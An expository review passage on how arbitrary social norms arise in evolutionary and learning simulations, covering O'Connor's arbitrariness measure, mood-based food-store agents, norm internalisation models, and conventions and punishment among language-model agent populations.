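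In a model, the probability of each equilibrium can come from the starting points that lead to it. Suppose people meet in pairs and earn 1 if both choose A, x if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. When a share p of them choose A, the A-choosers average p and the B-choosers average x(1 − p), so A spreads only if p is above x/(1 + x). If every starting mix is equally likely, A wins with probability 1/(1 + x), which is about 2% when x is 50.

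Probabilities can also come from records of real societies. George Murdock and Caterina Provost compared who does which work in 185 cultures, and O'Connor applied the measure to their data and to a sample of 402 languages.

| Choice | What happens | Arbitrariness in bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two equally good options | Each wins half the time | 1 |
| One option 50 times better | The better one wins 98% of the time | 0.14 |
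| Who hunts large aquatic animals | Always men | 0 |
| Who spins thread | Mostly women | 0.52 |
| Who makes leather goods | Men and women almost equally often | 0.99 |
| Order of subject, verb and object | Two of the six orders account for 87% of languages | 1.57 |

If all six word orders were equally common, the last figure would be 2.59. O'Connor argues that explanations should combine function and chance. Function helps explain why word orders that spread information evenly through a sentence tend to be common, but languages still differ.

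The figures depend on how finely researchers divide the range of choices. Suppose food-store populations end up spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6. If researchers sort the limits into bands 0.1 wide, there are four equally likely outcomes and the measure is 2 bits. With bands half as wide, it is 3 bits for the same populations. Researchers can still reasonably compare two conditions if they use the same bands for both. Competing populations that all land in one band would score 0.

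The measure also distinguishes cases that have nearly the same between-run variance. If half the runs end at 0.2 and half at 0.8, the variance of their averages is 0.09. If the runs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it is 0.083. When outcomes are grouped into bands of 0.1, the measure is 1 bit in the first case and 3.3 bits in the second. Anagnou and colleagues' variance shows how far apart the outcomes are, but it can't distinguish two possible norms from ten.

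In Axelrod's metanorms game, the measure depends on a small modelling choice. Galan and Izquierdo's collapse rate of about 70% gives 0.88 bits for whether the population has a norm at all, and Mahmoud and colleagues' rate of 13% gives 0.56 bits. Their programs differed only in how they handled ties. O'Connor accepts that the measure describes a model or a dataset, and advises researchers to choose the one that suits their question. Someone studying gender roles in farming societies that use ploughs, for example, should use data from those societies.

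By this measure, almost every regularity is a little arbitrary. If one independent society in a hundred lacked a ban on killing, the ban would score 0.08 bits, the same as Gilbert's lopsided game. A researcher who requires more than zero bits will therefore admit nearly every regularity, and one who requires half a bit must justify that threshold. Drifting traits would easily pass either threshold. The sensible approach is to report the measure alongside the evidence for social maintenance, without treating either as a substitute for the other.

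### Can there be a norm that nobody treats as binding?

The food-store agents do not treat the limit as binding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, a person who adopts a norm uses it both to guide their own behaviour and to judge other people's. In the 2023 model, these uses are separate, unconnected traits, bite size and sanction threshold, so agents can be hypocrites. Hypocrites are rare in noise-free populations because large bites attract punishment, but inconsistency is not itself punished.

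The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein distinguished behaviour that happens to fit a rule from behaviour that occurs because of the rule. An agent with a bite size of 0.4 takes 0.4 whether its neighbours are strict or never punish. Punishment explains why such agents are common, but they aren't following a rule.

Westra and Andrews would answer that the same is true of some human norms. A commuter who stands still on an escalator where everyone else walks gets jostled, and may learn to walk without ever thinking that there is a rule. People also obey the same norm for different reasons, such as fear, habit or conviction. If only conviction counted, some people in a queue could be following a norm while others were merely standing in line. Defining norms by a mental capacity also prevents that capacity from explaining them. If nothing counts as a norm without ought-thoughts, the claim that humans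 have norms because they have ought-thoughts can't be an empirical discovery.

These are good replies, but they don't address one problem. Suppose a village allows each family 0.4 units, but over the years every family starts taking 0.6 and stops complaining about others who do. The villagers can still say that they are all breaking the rule. In the food store, if thresholds and bites both rise to 0.6, the limit is 0.6 and nobody has done anything wrong. A definition that starts from behaviour cannot describe a whole community as violating its own standards. Westra and Andrews accept this and exclude ideals that nobody lives up to from what they want to explain, which is a large omission for anyone interested in why people criticise their own society.

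The psychological definitions easily exclude crickets, but they make it very hard to say whether infants, chimpanzees or simulated agents have norms, because researchers must first agree on the necessary mental state and then find a way to observe it. The behavioural definition lets researchers look for norms in a wide range of species and programs and then ask what produces each one, although it also counts crickets as having norms.

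Researchers who want a narrower definition of a norm can add distinctions that don't mention minds, and Westra and Andrews propose two. The first is whether a regularity continues without enforcement, as when a pedestrian waits for the signal on an empty street. The second is whether people also enforce the enforcement itself. Axelrod's metanorms game has this second layer and the food-store models don't, so by the second distinction his players have a richer norm than the food-store agents, even though his program fixes the forbidden act in advance.

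## Does the norm become part of the agents themselves?

In the 2023 food-store model, an agent takes the same bite all its life, however its neighbours treat it, so punishment only changes which agents survive. The later version gives each agent a mood, which rises and falls with events and shifts both its bite size and its sanction threshold. Anagnou and colleagues let evolution determine which events improve the mood and what a good mood does, to see whether punishment would change how agents respond to events.

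### From events to mood to bites

The design adapts a psychological model in which mood summarises how well things have been going recently. Each round, an agent receives eight signals. Four are its hunger (how much of its bite went unfilled), its average gain or loss of energy over the last ten rounds, the damage it took from punishment, and the damage its neighbours took. Three more are the share of neighbours close to starving, the share about to copy themselves, and the share breaking the limit. The last is the dummy stimulus.

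Each signal s<sub>i</sub> has an inherited weight w<sub>i</sub>, which starts as a random number between −1 and 1. The weighted signals add up to a push on the mood:

Δ = Σ s<sub>i</sub>w<sub>i</sub>

The push changes the mood M from one round to the next:

M<sub>new</sub> = (M<sub>old</sub> + αΔ) × β

Here α sets how strongly events affect mood, and β sets how much of the mood carries over. Both lie between 0 and 1 at the start and evolve. Two more inherited weights turn mood into behaviour:

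bite = B + M × w<sub>eat</sub>

threshold = S + M × w<sub>punish</sub>

where B and S are the inherited bite size and sanction threshold.

For example, an agent with a bite size of 0.4, a threshold of 0.5 and a neutral mood of 0 has been losing 0.3 units of energy per round. Its weight for energy change is 0.8 and its other signals are zero, so the push is −0.24. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.8, its mood becomes −0.096. If w<sub>eat</sub> is 0.5 and w<sub>punish</sub> is −0.5, its bite shrinks to about 0.35 and its threshold rises to about 0.55. The agent eats less and tolerates more until its mood recovers.

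Flipping the sign of all three weights would change the mood to +0.096 but leave the behaviour the same, because a positive mood would then reduce the bite. The program doesn't define a good mood, so the researchers call a mood good if gaining energy produces it.

### How the evolved responses differ

Because of this symmetry, a single weight means little, so the researchers looked at pairs of weights. They plotted each surviving population as a point, with its average weight for energy change on one axis and its average w<sub>eat</sub> on the other. If the two weights tend to share a sign, agents eat more when they are gaining energy and less when they are losing it.

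Under punishment, the two weights had a correlation of 0.65. The researchers explain that an agent losing energy has probably just been punished, so eating less protects it from further punishment. The weight for seeing neighbours punished correlated negatively with w<sub>eat</sub>, which means that agents also ate less after seeing others punished. Agents punished less when they were losing energy, which saved them the energy that punishing uses.

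Under competition, w<sub>eat</sub> had a strong positive correlation with the weight for hunger. The researchers conclude that competing agents eat more when things go badly, as a body does to correct a shortage, and that punishment reversed this response.

The evidence for the punishment half is stronger, because the response depends on how much damage a punishment does:

| Damage from one punishment | Correlation of energy-change weight with w<sub>eat</sub> | Correlation of energy-change weight with w<sub>punish</sub> |
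| --- | --- | --- |
| No punishment | 0.28 | |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.43 | −0.14 |
| 0.4 | 0.73 | −0.38 |
| 0.6 | 0.65 | −0.29 |
| 1.0 | 0.57 | −0.19 |

Anagnou and colleagues write that their results hold qualitatively at every level of damage, but at 0.1 the response is almost absent. It grows quickly as damage increases, which one would expect if punishment caused the response.

The correlation without punishment is also positive, at 0.28, so by the researchers' own reading competing agents ate slightly more when they were gaining energy. Only the hunger signal supports a reversal under competition, and its sign is uncertain. The paper's text defines hunger as the unfilled part of the bite, which is positive for an unfed agent. The printed formula subtracts the bite from the food, which makes hunger negative, so the same weights would lead unfed agents to eat less. The program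 probably follows the text, since eating more when hungry fits a race for food, but the reversal depends on that being true. The response also had little room to affect behavior under competition, because nearly every agent ate close to the maximum.

Chance can't easily explain the punishment result, because the average w<sub>eat</sub> varied more between punishing populations than the dummy weight did (variance 0.446 against 0.324), and few populations ended near zero. Selection seems to have pushed the weight towards one end or the other, as expected from the symmetry. Most of the other signal weights varied about as much as the dummy.

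Anagnou and colleagues call the whole set of weights a "mechanistic" norm, meaning a shared way of reacting instead of a shared amount. They even count the dummy weight as an arbitrary norm, because it settles as a by-product of punishment for other things. But like any drifting trait, it isn't socially maintained. The weights that connect energy loss to eating are better candidates for a norm, because punishment acts on the behaviour they produce.

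### Injecting a good mood

Correlations can mislead, so the researchers also changed the agents' mood directly. Every 500 rounds they injected 200 units of good mood into every agent, for 200 rounds at a time. On average, punishing populations ate more and punished more during the injections, but some did the opposite, especially in how much they punished.

The injection test confirms that nothing else in the simulation blocked the expected increase in bites, but it isn't independent evidence of how the weights evolved. In the equations, a bite changes by M × w<sub>eat</sub>, and the researchers chose the sign of each injection from the population's energy-change weight. Where the two weights share a sign, an injection has to increase bites unless something else in the simulation prevents it.

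The dose of 200 units was also about two thousand times the size of the example agent's mood, which was around −0.1. With a w<sub>eat</sub> of 0.5, it would add 100 to a bite that can't exceed about 1. The injections can therefore show the direction of the response, but not whether ordinary moods change behaviour by a meaningful amount.

### Booms, crashes and small populations

A population can starve if it grows too large for the lean half of the 200-round food cycle. Suppose 160 agents enter the lean half with 6 units of energy each and an empty store. They hold 960 units in total and burn 16 per round, while about 3.6 units of food arrive. Their reserves would run out after roughly 77 of the 100 lean rounds, and many agents would die before then.

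Anagnou and colleagues argue that the mood response prevents these crashes. Agents that gain energy in good times eat more, but they also punish more, which slows the growth of the population. In bad times they eat less, which leaves food in the store, and they waste less energy on punishing. No agent needs to predict the lean season or guess what others are thinking. Eating less helps less than it might seem, because the store refills at the same rate however little is left in it, so the agents save food for later but don't increase the supply.

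The plots that show populations avoiding the crash come from selected runs, in which punishment was heavy and energy use low. Of the 187 punishing populations that survived, the researchers put 36 in this group. The other 151 used a lot of energy and kept booming and crashing. The response was stronger in the 36, with a correlation of 0.79 between the energy-change weight and w<sub>eat</sub>, compared with 0.61 in the rest. With so few populations, that difference could be partly luck. Picking runs by low energy use also favours small populations, because fewer agents eat less in total.

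Agents in the selected populations had steadier average energy in the lean season and could always take full bites. But the populations stayed very small because they lost so much energy to punishment. This makes it hard to tell whether mood regulated them, since punishment that keeps killing agents would keep a population small even if mood had no effect. Running the same populations with w<sub>eat</sub> and w<sub>punish</sub> fixed at zero would separate the two explanations.

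It's also doubtful whether the crashes were a greater danger than punishment. All 1,000 competing populations were still alive at round 2,000, so the crashes never killed a whole population, though they may have killed most of its agents. Punishment at the standard damage wiped out 813 populations. The researchers acknowledge that "the medicine in some ways might be worse than the disease".

The researchers propose a remedy that they leave to future work. Once agents share an emotional response, one could lower another's mood with a signal, such as yelling, and get it to eat less without physically damaging it. They acknowledge that "emotional free-riders" might evolve to ignore the signal and eat as they like. The simulations so far contain no signals, so they show regulation only where agents physically damage one another.

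### Agents that value the norm itself

Anagnou and colleagues describe the evolved response as a simple social preference, a motive that takes other agents' reactions into account. They compare it to the economist Robert Frank's idea that emotions such as guilt commit people to act against their immediate interest. The food-store response looks more like caution than guilt, because eating less after a loss protects the agent's own energy.

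Internalisation usually means something stronger. According to *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology*, internalised norms are goals in themselves and motivate people regardless of payoffs and sanctions. They save people the effort of working out whether obeying is worthwhile, but make their behaviour less flexible. Gintis (2004), in *The genetic side of gene-culture coevolution*, modelled the capacity to internalise norms as a single gene. If the norm improves its followers' biological fitness, the version of the gene that allows internalisation is evolutionarily stable for plausible patterns of upbringing.

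Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, let the capacity vary by degree. Their agents choose whether to join in collective work and whether to punish free-riders, and they pick whatever gives them the most utility. Lozano, Gavrilets and Sánchez (2020), in *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, write the central part of that utility as

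u = (1 − η)π + vηx

where π is the material payoff, x is 1 if the agent cooperates and 0 if it doesn't, v is the value the norm puts on cooperating, and η is the inherited degree of internalisation. An agent with η = 0 cares only about payoffs, and one with η = 1 cares only about the norm. Suppose cooperating leaves an agent 0.25 worse off and v is 1. It cooperates if η is greater than 0.25(1 − η), which means an η above 0.2. If other agents would punish it by at least 0.25 for free-riding, it cooperates even with η at zero.

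Gavrilets and Richerson found that internalisation evolves under a wide range of conditions, and much more easily when the group's norm calls for punishing free-riders. Norms that only promoted participation were not effective. Most agents ended up with intermediate levels of internalisation, but some populations also contained a few who would make extreme sacrifices and a few whom norms didn't affect at all. NIMBioS, the institute where Gavrilets worked, compared these extremes to suicide bombers and psychopaths, but that comparison goes far beyond what the simulation shows.

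In *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, Kido and Takezawa (2024) reran this model with 121 combinations of the values placed on cooperating and on punishing. When the norm valued both at 0.5, cooperation evolved reliably. When it valued cooperating at 1.0 and punishing at 0.5, only about 3% of agents cooperated. They suggest that free-riders exploit agents who have internalised a strong duty to cooperate, and who therefore leave fewer offspring. Internalising a duty to punish sustained cooperation better. In groups where more than half the members punished, most members cooperated, including selfish agents who did so to avoid punishment.

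Kido and Takezawa then added a second inherited trait, the satisfaction of doing what most others do. It stayed close to zero if it started there. If agents already had a moderate amount of it, perhaps because copying the majority had been useful in other parts of life, cooperation evolved under many more norms. Runs tended to end in one of two states:

| Kind of society | Agents who cooperate | Agents who punish | Average strength of conformity |
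| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held together by punishment | 86% | 48% | 0.14 |
| Held together by conformity | 39% | 10% | 0.43 |

Many runs began with conformity and later switched to punishment, after which conformity faded. In Henrich and Boyd's model, a little conformity keeps punishment going indefinitely, but in these runs conformity and punishment mostly replaced each other. Kido and Takezawa think the difference may arise because their agents genetically inherit the tendency to conform but acquire their behaviour culturally.

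Inequality can keep agents from internalising a norm. In the model by Lozano and colleagues, agents fight over the proceeds of collective work, and the higher-ranked agent wins 90% of the time. When rank could grow without limit, the lower half of the population cooperated and the upper half lived off them. Hardly anyone internalised the norm, because the agents who might have benefited from internalising it rarely reproduced. When the researchers limited the differences in rank, internalisation evolved to a significant degree.

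Unlike Gintis's model, the models of collective work all include competition between groups. In Kido and Takezawa's version, more cooperative groups leave more copies, while selection among individuals always works against internalising. The food-store response evolves in a single population because it benefits the agent that has it. The other large difference is where the norm comes from. Gavrilets and Richerson fix its content in advance, as Axelrod does with his forbidden act, and only the willingness to care about it evolves. In the food-store simulation, the limit and the reaction evolve together. *Modelling social norms* describes work by Erik Kimbrough and co-workers in which the content also emerges, as agents try to reduce one another's dissatisfaction with how much each consumes.

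Guilt models fall between these approaches. Anagnou and colleagues cite one by Theodor Cimpeanu, Luis Moniz Pereira and The Anh Han, which studies when guilt would be materially worthwhile. They object that guilt in that model is a finished mechanism that an agent either has or lacks, whereas the weights in their own model could have evolved to produce many different reactions. This is a fair distinction, although they too fixed parts of their model in advance, including the eight signals and the use of a single number for mood.

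Moving evolved agents into a population where nobody can punish would show how much of the norm they carry with them. A strong internaliser in Gavrilets and Richerson's model would keep cooperating, because its utility includes the norm. A food-store agent would hold back only while it was losing energy, so among greedy neighbours it would eat even less in a lean season, and both the agent and its restraint would probably die out.

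## Do learning agents and language models settle on arbitrary norms?

In the food-store models, punishment changes a population mainly by changing which agents leave copies. Researchers have also looked for norms among agents whose individual behaviour changes. Some learn by trial and error. A neural network chooses their actions, and a training program adjusts the network to make rewarded actions more frequent. Others are language models, which are networks trained on huge amounts of human text. A language model's network stays the same during the game, and its behaviour changes only because researchers include earlier rounds in its instructions.

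Learning makes punishment harder to sustain. Selection in the food store can take hundreds of rounds to remove a habit of punishing that slightly harms the punisher, but a learning agent that loses reward whenever it punishes will tend to stop within its lifetime. Researchers therefore have to give learning agents a reason to punish.

### A taboo on a harmless berry

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues trained agents to gather berries on a grid. Each population had 12 agents, and eight of them played at a time, for 1,000 steps. The berries were worth 4 points each and came in 24 colours, one of which was poisonous. Starting 100 steps after eating a poisonous berry, an agent got only 1 point for each further berry. Agents could also fire a beam at each other. The agent that fired it lost 20 points, and the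 agent it hit lost 35.

Each population played one of three versions of the game: one with no taboo, one with a taboo on the poisonous berry, and one with taboos on both the poisonous berry and a harmless one. Eating a taboo berry marked an agent with a change of colour that only the other agents could see. Hitting a marked agent earned 35 points, for a net gain of 15. Köster and colleagues call the taboo on the harmless berry a "silly rule", a term from earlier work for rules that don't directly affect anyone's welfare, such as what colour to wear to a funeral.

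Populations without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison, because its effect came so long after they ate the berry. Punishment can come much sooner. A taboo berry gives an agent 4 points and a punishment takes away 35, so eating one loses points on average if the chance of punishment is above about 11%. The same calculation applies when the taboo berry is harmless.

The agents first stopped hitting unmarked agents, which had harmed both the hitter and the target. They then got better at hitting marked agents and did so more often, until agents ate fewer taboo berries and punishment declined. Punishment declined faster in populations with two taboos. Late in training, these populations ate fewer forbidden berries than those with one taboo, although twice as many kinds were forbidden. Some populations with one taboo also started hitting unmarked agents again, but none with two taboos did.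 Köster and colleagues think the silly rule gives agents more practice at punishing and complying.

Each punishment of a marked agent reduces the group's total reward by 20 points. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten stages and compared the groups' total reward. Populations with the silly rule did better in the third, fourth and fifth stages, although the difference in the fifth is not statistically significant after correcting for ten comparisons. The advantage then disappeared. It tended to be larger when more kinds of berry or a longer delay made the poison harder to identify, but the pattern was uneven.

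These results explain why a group might benefit from an arbitrary rule, but not how it would acquire one. The experimenters chose the taboo, as Axelrod chose his forbidden act, and kept it the same in every run of a given version. They also made punishing profitable, so nobody gained by leaving it to others. Köster and colleagues acknowledged that they had not shown norms emerging and named this as the next step.

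### Learning what the group punishes

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, removed the list of forbidden acts. Each agent has a second network, a classifier, that predicts whether the group would punish the behaviour in view. The classifier learns from every occasion when any agent could have punished another. An agent earns a bonus for punishing when its classifier predicts punishment, and a penalty twice as large for punishing when it doesn't. This gives agents a built-in incentive to punish as others do, much like the conformist copying in Henrich and Boyd's model.

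In one game, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. The larger a colour's share of the field, the faster its berries grow. If growth is proportional to that share, berries in a field split evenly between the three colours grow a third as fast as in a field of one colour. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green, and no agent prefers blue. Planting takes time away from eating, so agents are tempted to let others do it. Each agent takes on the colour it last planted and tends to turn grey when it eats, so the others can recognise free-riders.

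Vinitsky and colleagues ran this game 20 times. With classifiers, one colour filled more than half the field on average, and agents earned more than they did without classifiers. The winning colour differed between runs and was sometimes blue. Blue is a worse outcome than red, because half the agents earn twice as much from a red field as from a blue one and the other half earn the same from either.

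The researchers attribute this to a bandwagon effect. Agents act almost randomly at first, and by chance they may punish planters of red slightly more often than planters of blue. The classifiers learn this pattern, the bonuses encourage agents to repeat it, and the classifiers then learn from a clearer pattern. Once a colour was established, agents punished each other more for planting anything else.

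This is the closest counterpart to the food-store result among learning agents, but the growth rule also rewards matching, just as the risk of collision rewards drivers for keeping to the same side of the road. A blue field might therefore stay blue for some time even if punishment stopped. Switching off the beam in populations that had already settled on a color would show how much the norm depends on punishment.

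The norms were also stable partly because the designers stopped training the classifiers after 50 million steps. In another game, in which agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, the designers let the classifiers keep learning. The group's reward rose early and then fell. One of their explanations is that once everyone obeys, the classifiers get no examples of violations and lose the ability to recognize them. Vengefulness drifts in Axelrod's game for a similar reason.

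### Agreeing on a name without punishment

Language models can reach a convention without any separate act of punishment. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. The program repeatedly paired two copies at random, and each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each copy saw its last five encounters but wasn't told that it belonged to a population.

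Three of the four models agreed on a letter within about 15 rounds, and the oldest took longer. Populations of 200 also reached agreement. The winning letter varied between runs, but some letters won much more often than others. Ashery and colleagues shuffled the list of letters for each player at every encounter, so its order can't explain this difference.

Part of the explanation is that single agents have preferences. When the list included the whole alphabet, agents strongly preferred A, and every population settled on it. But a preference can also develop during the game. When copies of Llama 3.1 could choose only between Q and M, they first chose each letter about equally often. They kept their letter after a match and usually switched after a mismatch. After two mismatches, an agent that had played M and then Q chose M 85% of the time, while one that had played Q and then M chose Q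 45% of the time, so populations tended to settle on M.

This tilt also affects how long a convention lasts. When Ashery and colleagues added agents that always used the other letter, the share needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letter. Populations of Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents, so for that model only one of the two conventions lasted.

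*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) ran the naming game with 12 openly available models, and ten usually formed a convention. In those runs, all the agents saw the names in the same order, which could have helped them agree. When each agent had its own shuffled list, seven of the eight models tested still agreed in every run, but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Small changes in wording mattered more. Phi-3 agreed in 90% of runs when a sentence described its character, but never agreed when a table replaced that sentence. A small version of Llama 3.1 went from never agreeing to always agreeing when its description made it self-interested.

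### Why large groups stop varying

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) gave agents only two words to choose between, deliberately using words associated with social bias. They recorded how likely a model was to pick each word after every possible history, and used those probabilities to simulate far larger populations than they could run directly. With GPT-4o and the pair "African" and "White", the share of runs ending on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and finally 100% as the population grew. On O'Connor's measure, arbitrariness fell from 0.95 bits to 0.86, 0.14 and 0.

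The population size at which the same word won every run ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Early luck matters less in larger groups. If every agent's first choice is a coin toss, the share choosing a given word typically differs from 50% by about 10 percentage points among 24 agents, but by half a point among 10,000. In a group that large, a slight bias towards one word is enough to decide every run.

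The losing word may still be a stable convention. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) describes how agents change opinions using a pull towards the majority and a built-in bias. Let m be the share holding opinion A minus the share holding B. In a standard model of this kind, an agent adopts A with probability

½[1 + tanh(βm + h)]

where β is the strength of the majority's pull, h is the bias towards A, and tanh is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1. Take invented values of 1.5 for β and 0.1 for h. A large population that starts with more than about 40% holding A ends with about 95% holding it, and one that starts lower ends with only about 10%. Both outcomes are stable. But if first opinions are coin tosses, about 13% of populations of 20 start below the 40% mark, and practically no population of 500 does.

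As groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, the measured pull of the majority stayed about the same or increased, while the measured bias tended to shrink. A weaker bias can still decide every run in a larger group, because chance has less effect there, so this need not conflict with Flint and colleagues' finding that one word wins more reliably in larger groups.

Anagnou and Salge conclude that above the threshold size the convention no longer counts as a norm, because every population settles on the same one. But with the pair "her" and "his", populations of two of the models settled on "her" and populations of the other two settled on "his". Whether the outcome could have been different therefore depends on whether the choice of model counts as one of the conditions. Surviving populations in the food store were small, and the variety there might also shrink in larger ones.

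### Punishment among language models

*Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) adapts Axelrod's game for seven copies of GPT-4. An agent gains about 30 points by cheating on a test. Punishing another agent takes 90 points from it and 20 from the punisher. These figures are ten times Axelrod's. The agents take turns discussing the scores before deciding whom to punish, and each agent's instructions describe how bold and vengeful it is.

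Horiguchi and colleagues ran ten discussions among agents that were both bold and vengeful. In two of them, nearly everyone cheated, and the agents that punished cheating were punished. The researchers call this a type of metanorm, but it is the reverse of Axelrod's, in which people punish those who fail to punish. The result fits the idea that punishment can support whatever behaviour is common, including cheating.

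The study also evolved short personality descriptions over 40 generations, using the model to reword them. In one of the five trials a large share of agents cheated, while in two others cheats soon disappeared. The outcome seems to vary between runs, but 40 generations may be too few to tell, since 100 were too few in Axelrod's game.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had seven copies of a model play a game for 15 rounds. Each round, every agent gets 20 tokens and joins either a group whose members can reward and punish one another or one whose members can't. Each agent then decides how much to put into its group's pot. The program multiplies the pot by 1.6 and divides it equally within the group. In the group with sanctions, an agent can spend a token to give another agent one token or take away three.

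If all seven join the same group, an agent that contributes nothing instead of 20 tokens gains about 15.4. One punishment token from each of the others would take away 18, so mild punishment by everybody is enough to deter it. These are some of the results, with human figures from an earlier experiment:

| Players | Average contribution | Joined the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
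| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 18.3 | 93% in the final rounds | 1.66 | Close to 0 in the final rounds |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

The o1 and o3 models reason at length before answering, and most of them cooperated less than the other models. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) also found that o1 cooperated less than GPT-4o in three different games. All the models tended to reward rather than punish, so Llama reached human levels of contribution without relying on the threat of punishment that kept the human groups cooperating.

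Bin Tareaf's models did pay to punish when punishment was the only sanction available. Groups of four played ten rounds, and in the typical model at least one agent punished in 97% of runs. The option to punish usually raises contributions among people, but here it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent most on punishing. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues used mostly larger models and also offered rewards, so either difference could explain why punishment was so rare in their study.

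A sanction can maintain a norm only if agents respond to it. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had six sizes of the Qwen 2.5 model play a repeated public goods game. People's contributions decline over the rounds, but the models' contributions stayed flat or rose at every size. Teo concludes that a model picks a way of playing that suits the general type of game and doesn't revise it during the game. If so, a group of such agents could appear to have a stable norm even though nothing its members did to one another maintained it.

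### Who supplies the stakes?

Anagnou and Salge object that in these experiments the researchers supply both the world and the agents' goals. Players in the naming game have instructions to maximise their points, which they earn by matching, and older models had already shown that such payoffs produce conventions. The experiments therefore show that language models can sustain a norm, but not which norms they would form without a score to maximise. Laboratory experiments with people have the same weakness, but researchers know much more about what people care about outside the laboratory. In ordinary use, a firm might ask an agent to buy supplies cheaply, and the agent's training might also incline it to help the seller's agent, with no points for either.

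The objection limits what the experiments show about the models' own tendencies, but the outcomes are just as arbitrary. The food-store program also gives agents a stake, since they die without energy, but it doesn't set the limit on bites. Likewise, the naming game rewards any shared letter equally.

The models' training is a more serious problem for arbitrariness. The agents in a population are usually copies of one model, with the same learned preferences, and that model may have encountered the experiment in its training text. *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) argues that the results of the naming game can't be told apart from a model reproducing what it learned in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Ashery and colleagues, 2025) answers that the strength and direction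 of the collective bias differ between models, which memorised patterns don't easily explain. The reply defends the finding about bias well but is weaker on why the agents agree at all, since a model that recognised the game would have learned that players are supposed to converge, though not on which letter.

A different game, the ultimatum game, provides direct evidence of recall. One player offers a share of 100 points, and both get nothing if the other player rejects it. People often reject offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf changed the rules so that rejecting earned 40 points, which made it profitable to reject any lower offer. Only one of the 12 models adjusted its threshold correctly. Qwen3-32B began to reject offers up to 30 but still accepted 33 and 37, which matches human behaviour in the original game rather than the new payoffs.

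Anagnou and Salge suggest that models also have "emulated stakes", meaning they act as if something mattered to them because the people who wrote their training text acted that way. They cite a 2026 study by Bito and colleagues in which models voted in simulated meetings after simulated colleagues argued for the other side. Five of six models showed signs of conforming for social reasons, for example by giving way more often when votes were named instead of secret. This tendency could help real groups of agents form norms, but the simulated colleagues in these experiments may not be able to respond. Anagnou and Salge make this point about a similar study, in which the rest of the group was only text in the instructions.

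### What a fair test would need

A fair test of arbitrariness would start with options between which the model is neutral. Llama 3.1's tilt towards M shows that checking the model's first choice isn't enough to establish this. Flint and colleagues' method gives the probability of each choice after every history, so researchers could keep only pairs of options for which swapping the two options in a history also swaps their probabilities.

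The number of runs and the size of the population matter too. An outcome that occurs in 5% of runs has a 13% chance of never appearing in 40 runs, but less than a 1% chance in 100 runs. Repeating the test with 10, 100 and 1,000 agents would show whether the variety persists in larger populations or comes only from chance in small ones.

Norms that depend on punishment need to be checked as in the food store, by comparing the results with populations that can't punish and by turning punishment off once populations have settled. Anagnou and Salge warn that a language model may apologise and promise to change without changing, so researchers have to measure what agents do.

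They also propose running the same situation with and without explicit payoffs, to show what the model prioritizes without a score. Comparing a model before and after the fine-tuning that makes it a helpful assistant would help show where those priorities came from. Changing the payoffs so that the familiar answer loses, as Bin Tareaf did, would show whether the model is recalling a known result.

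A version of the food store could combine these features. Language-model agents would draw an unfamiliar resource from a shared supply, in amounts from 1 to 97 units, and could punish one another for taking too much. Equal shares are an obvious choice for a model trained on human text, so the supply should grow back at a rate that is hard to divide equally among the agents. If populations with punishment settled on different limits, such as 20, 45 and 70 units, while those without it took the maximum, the result would resemble that of the original food store. If every population with punishment settled on the same limit, the most likely explanation would be a preference that all the agents acquired in training.
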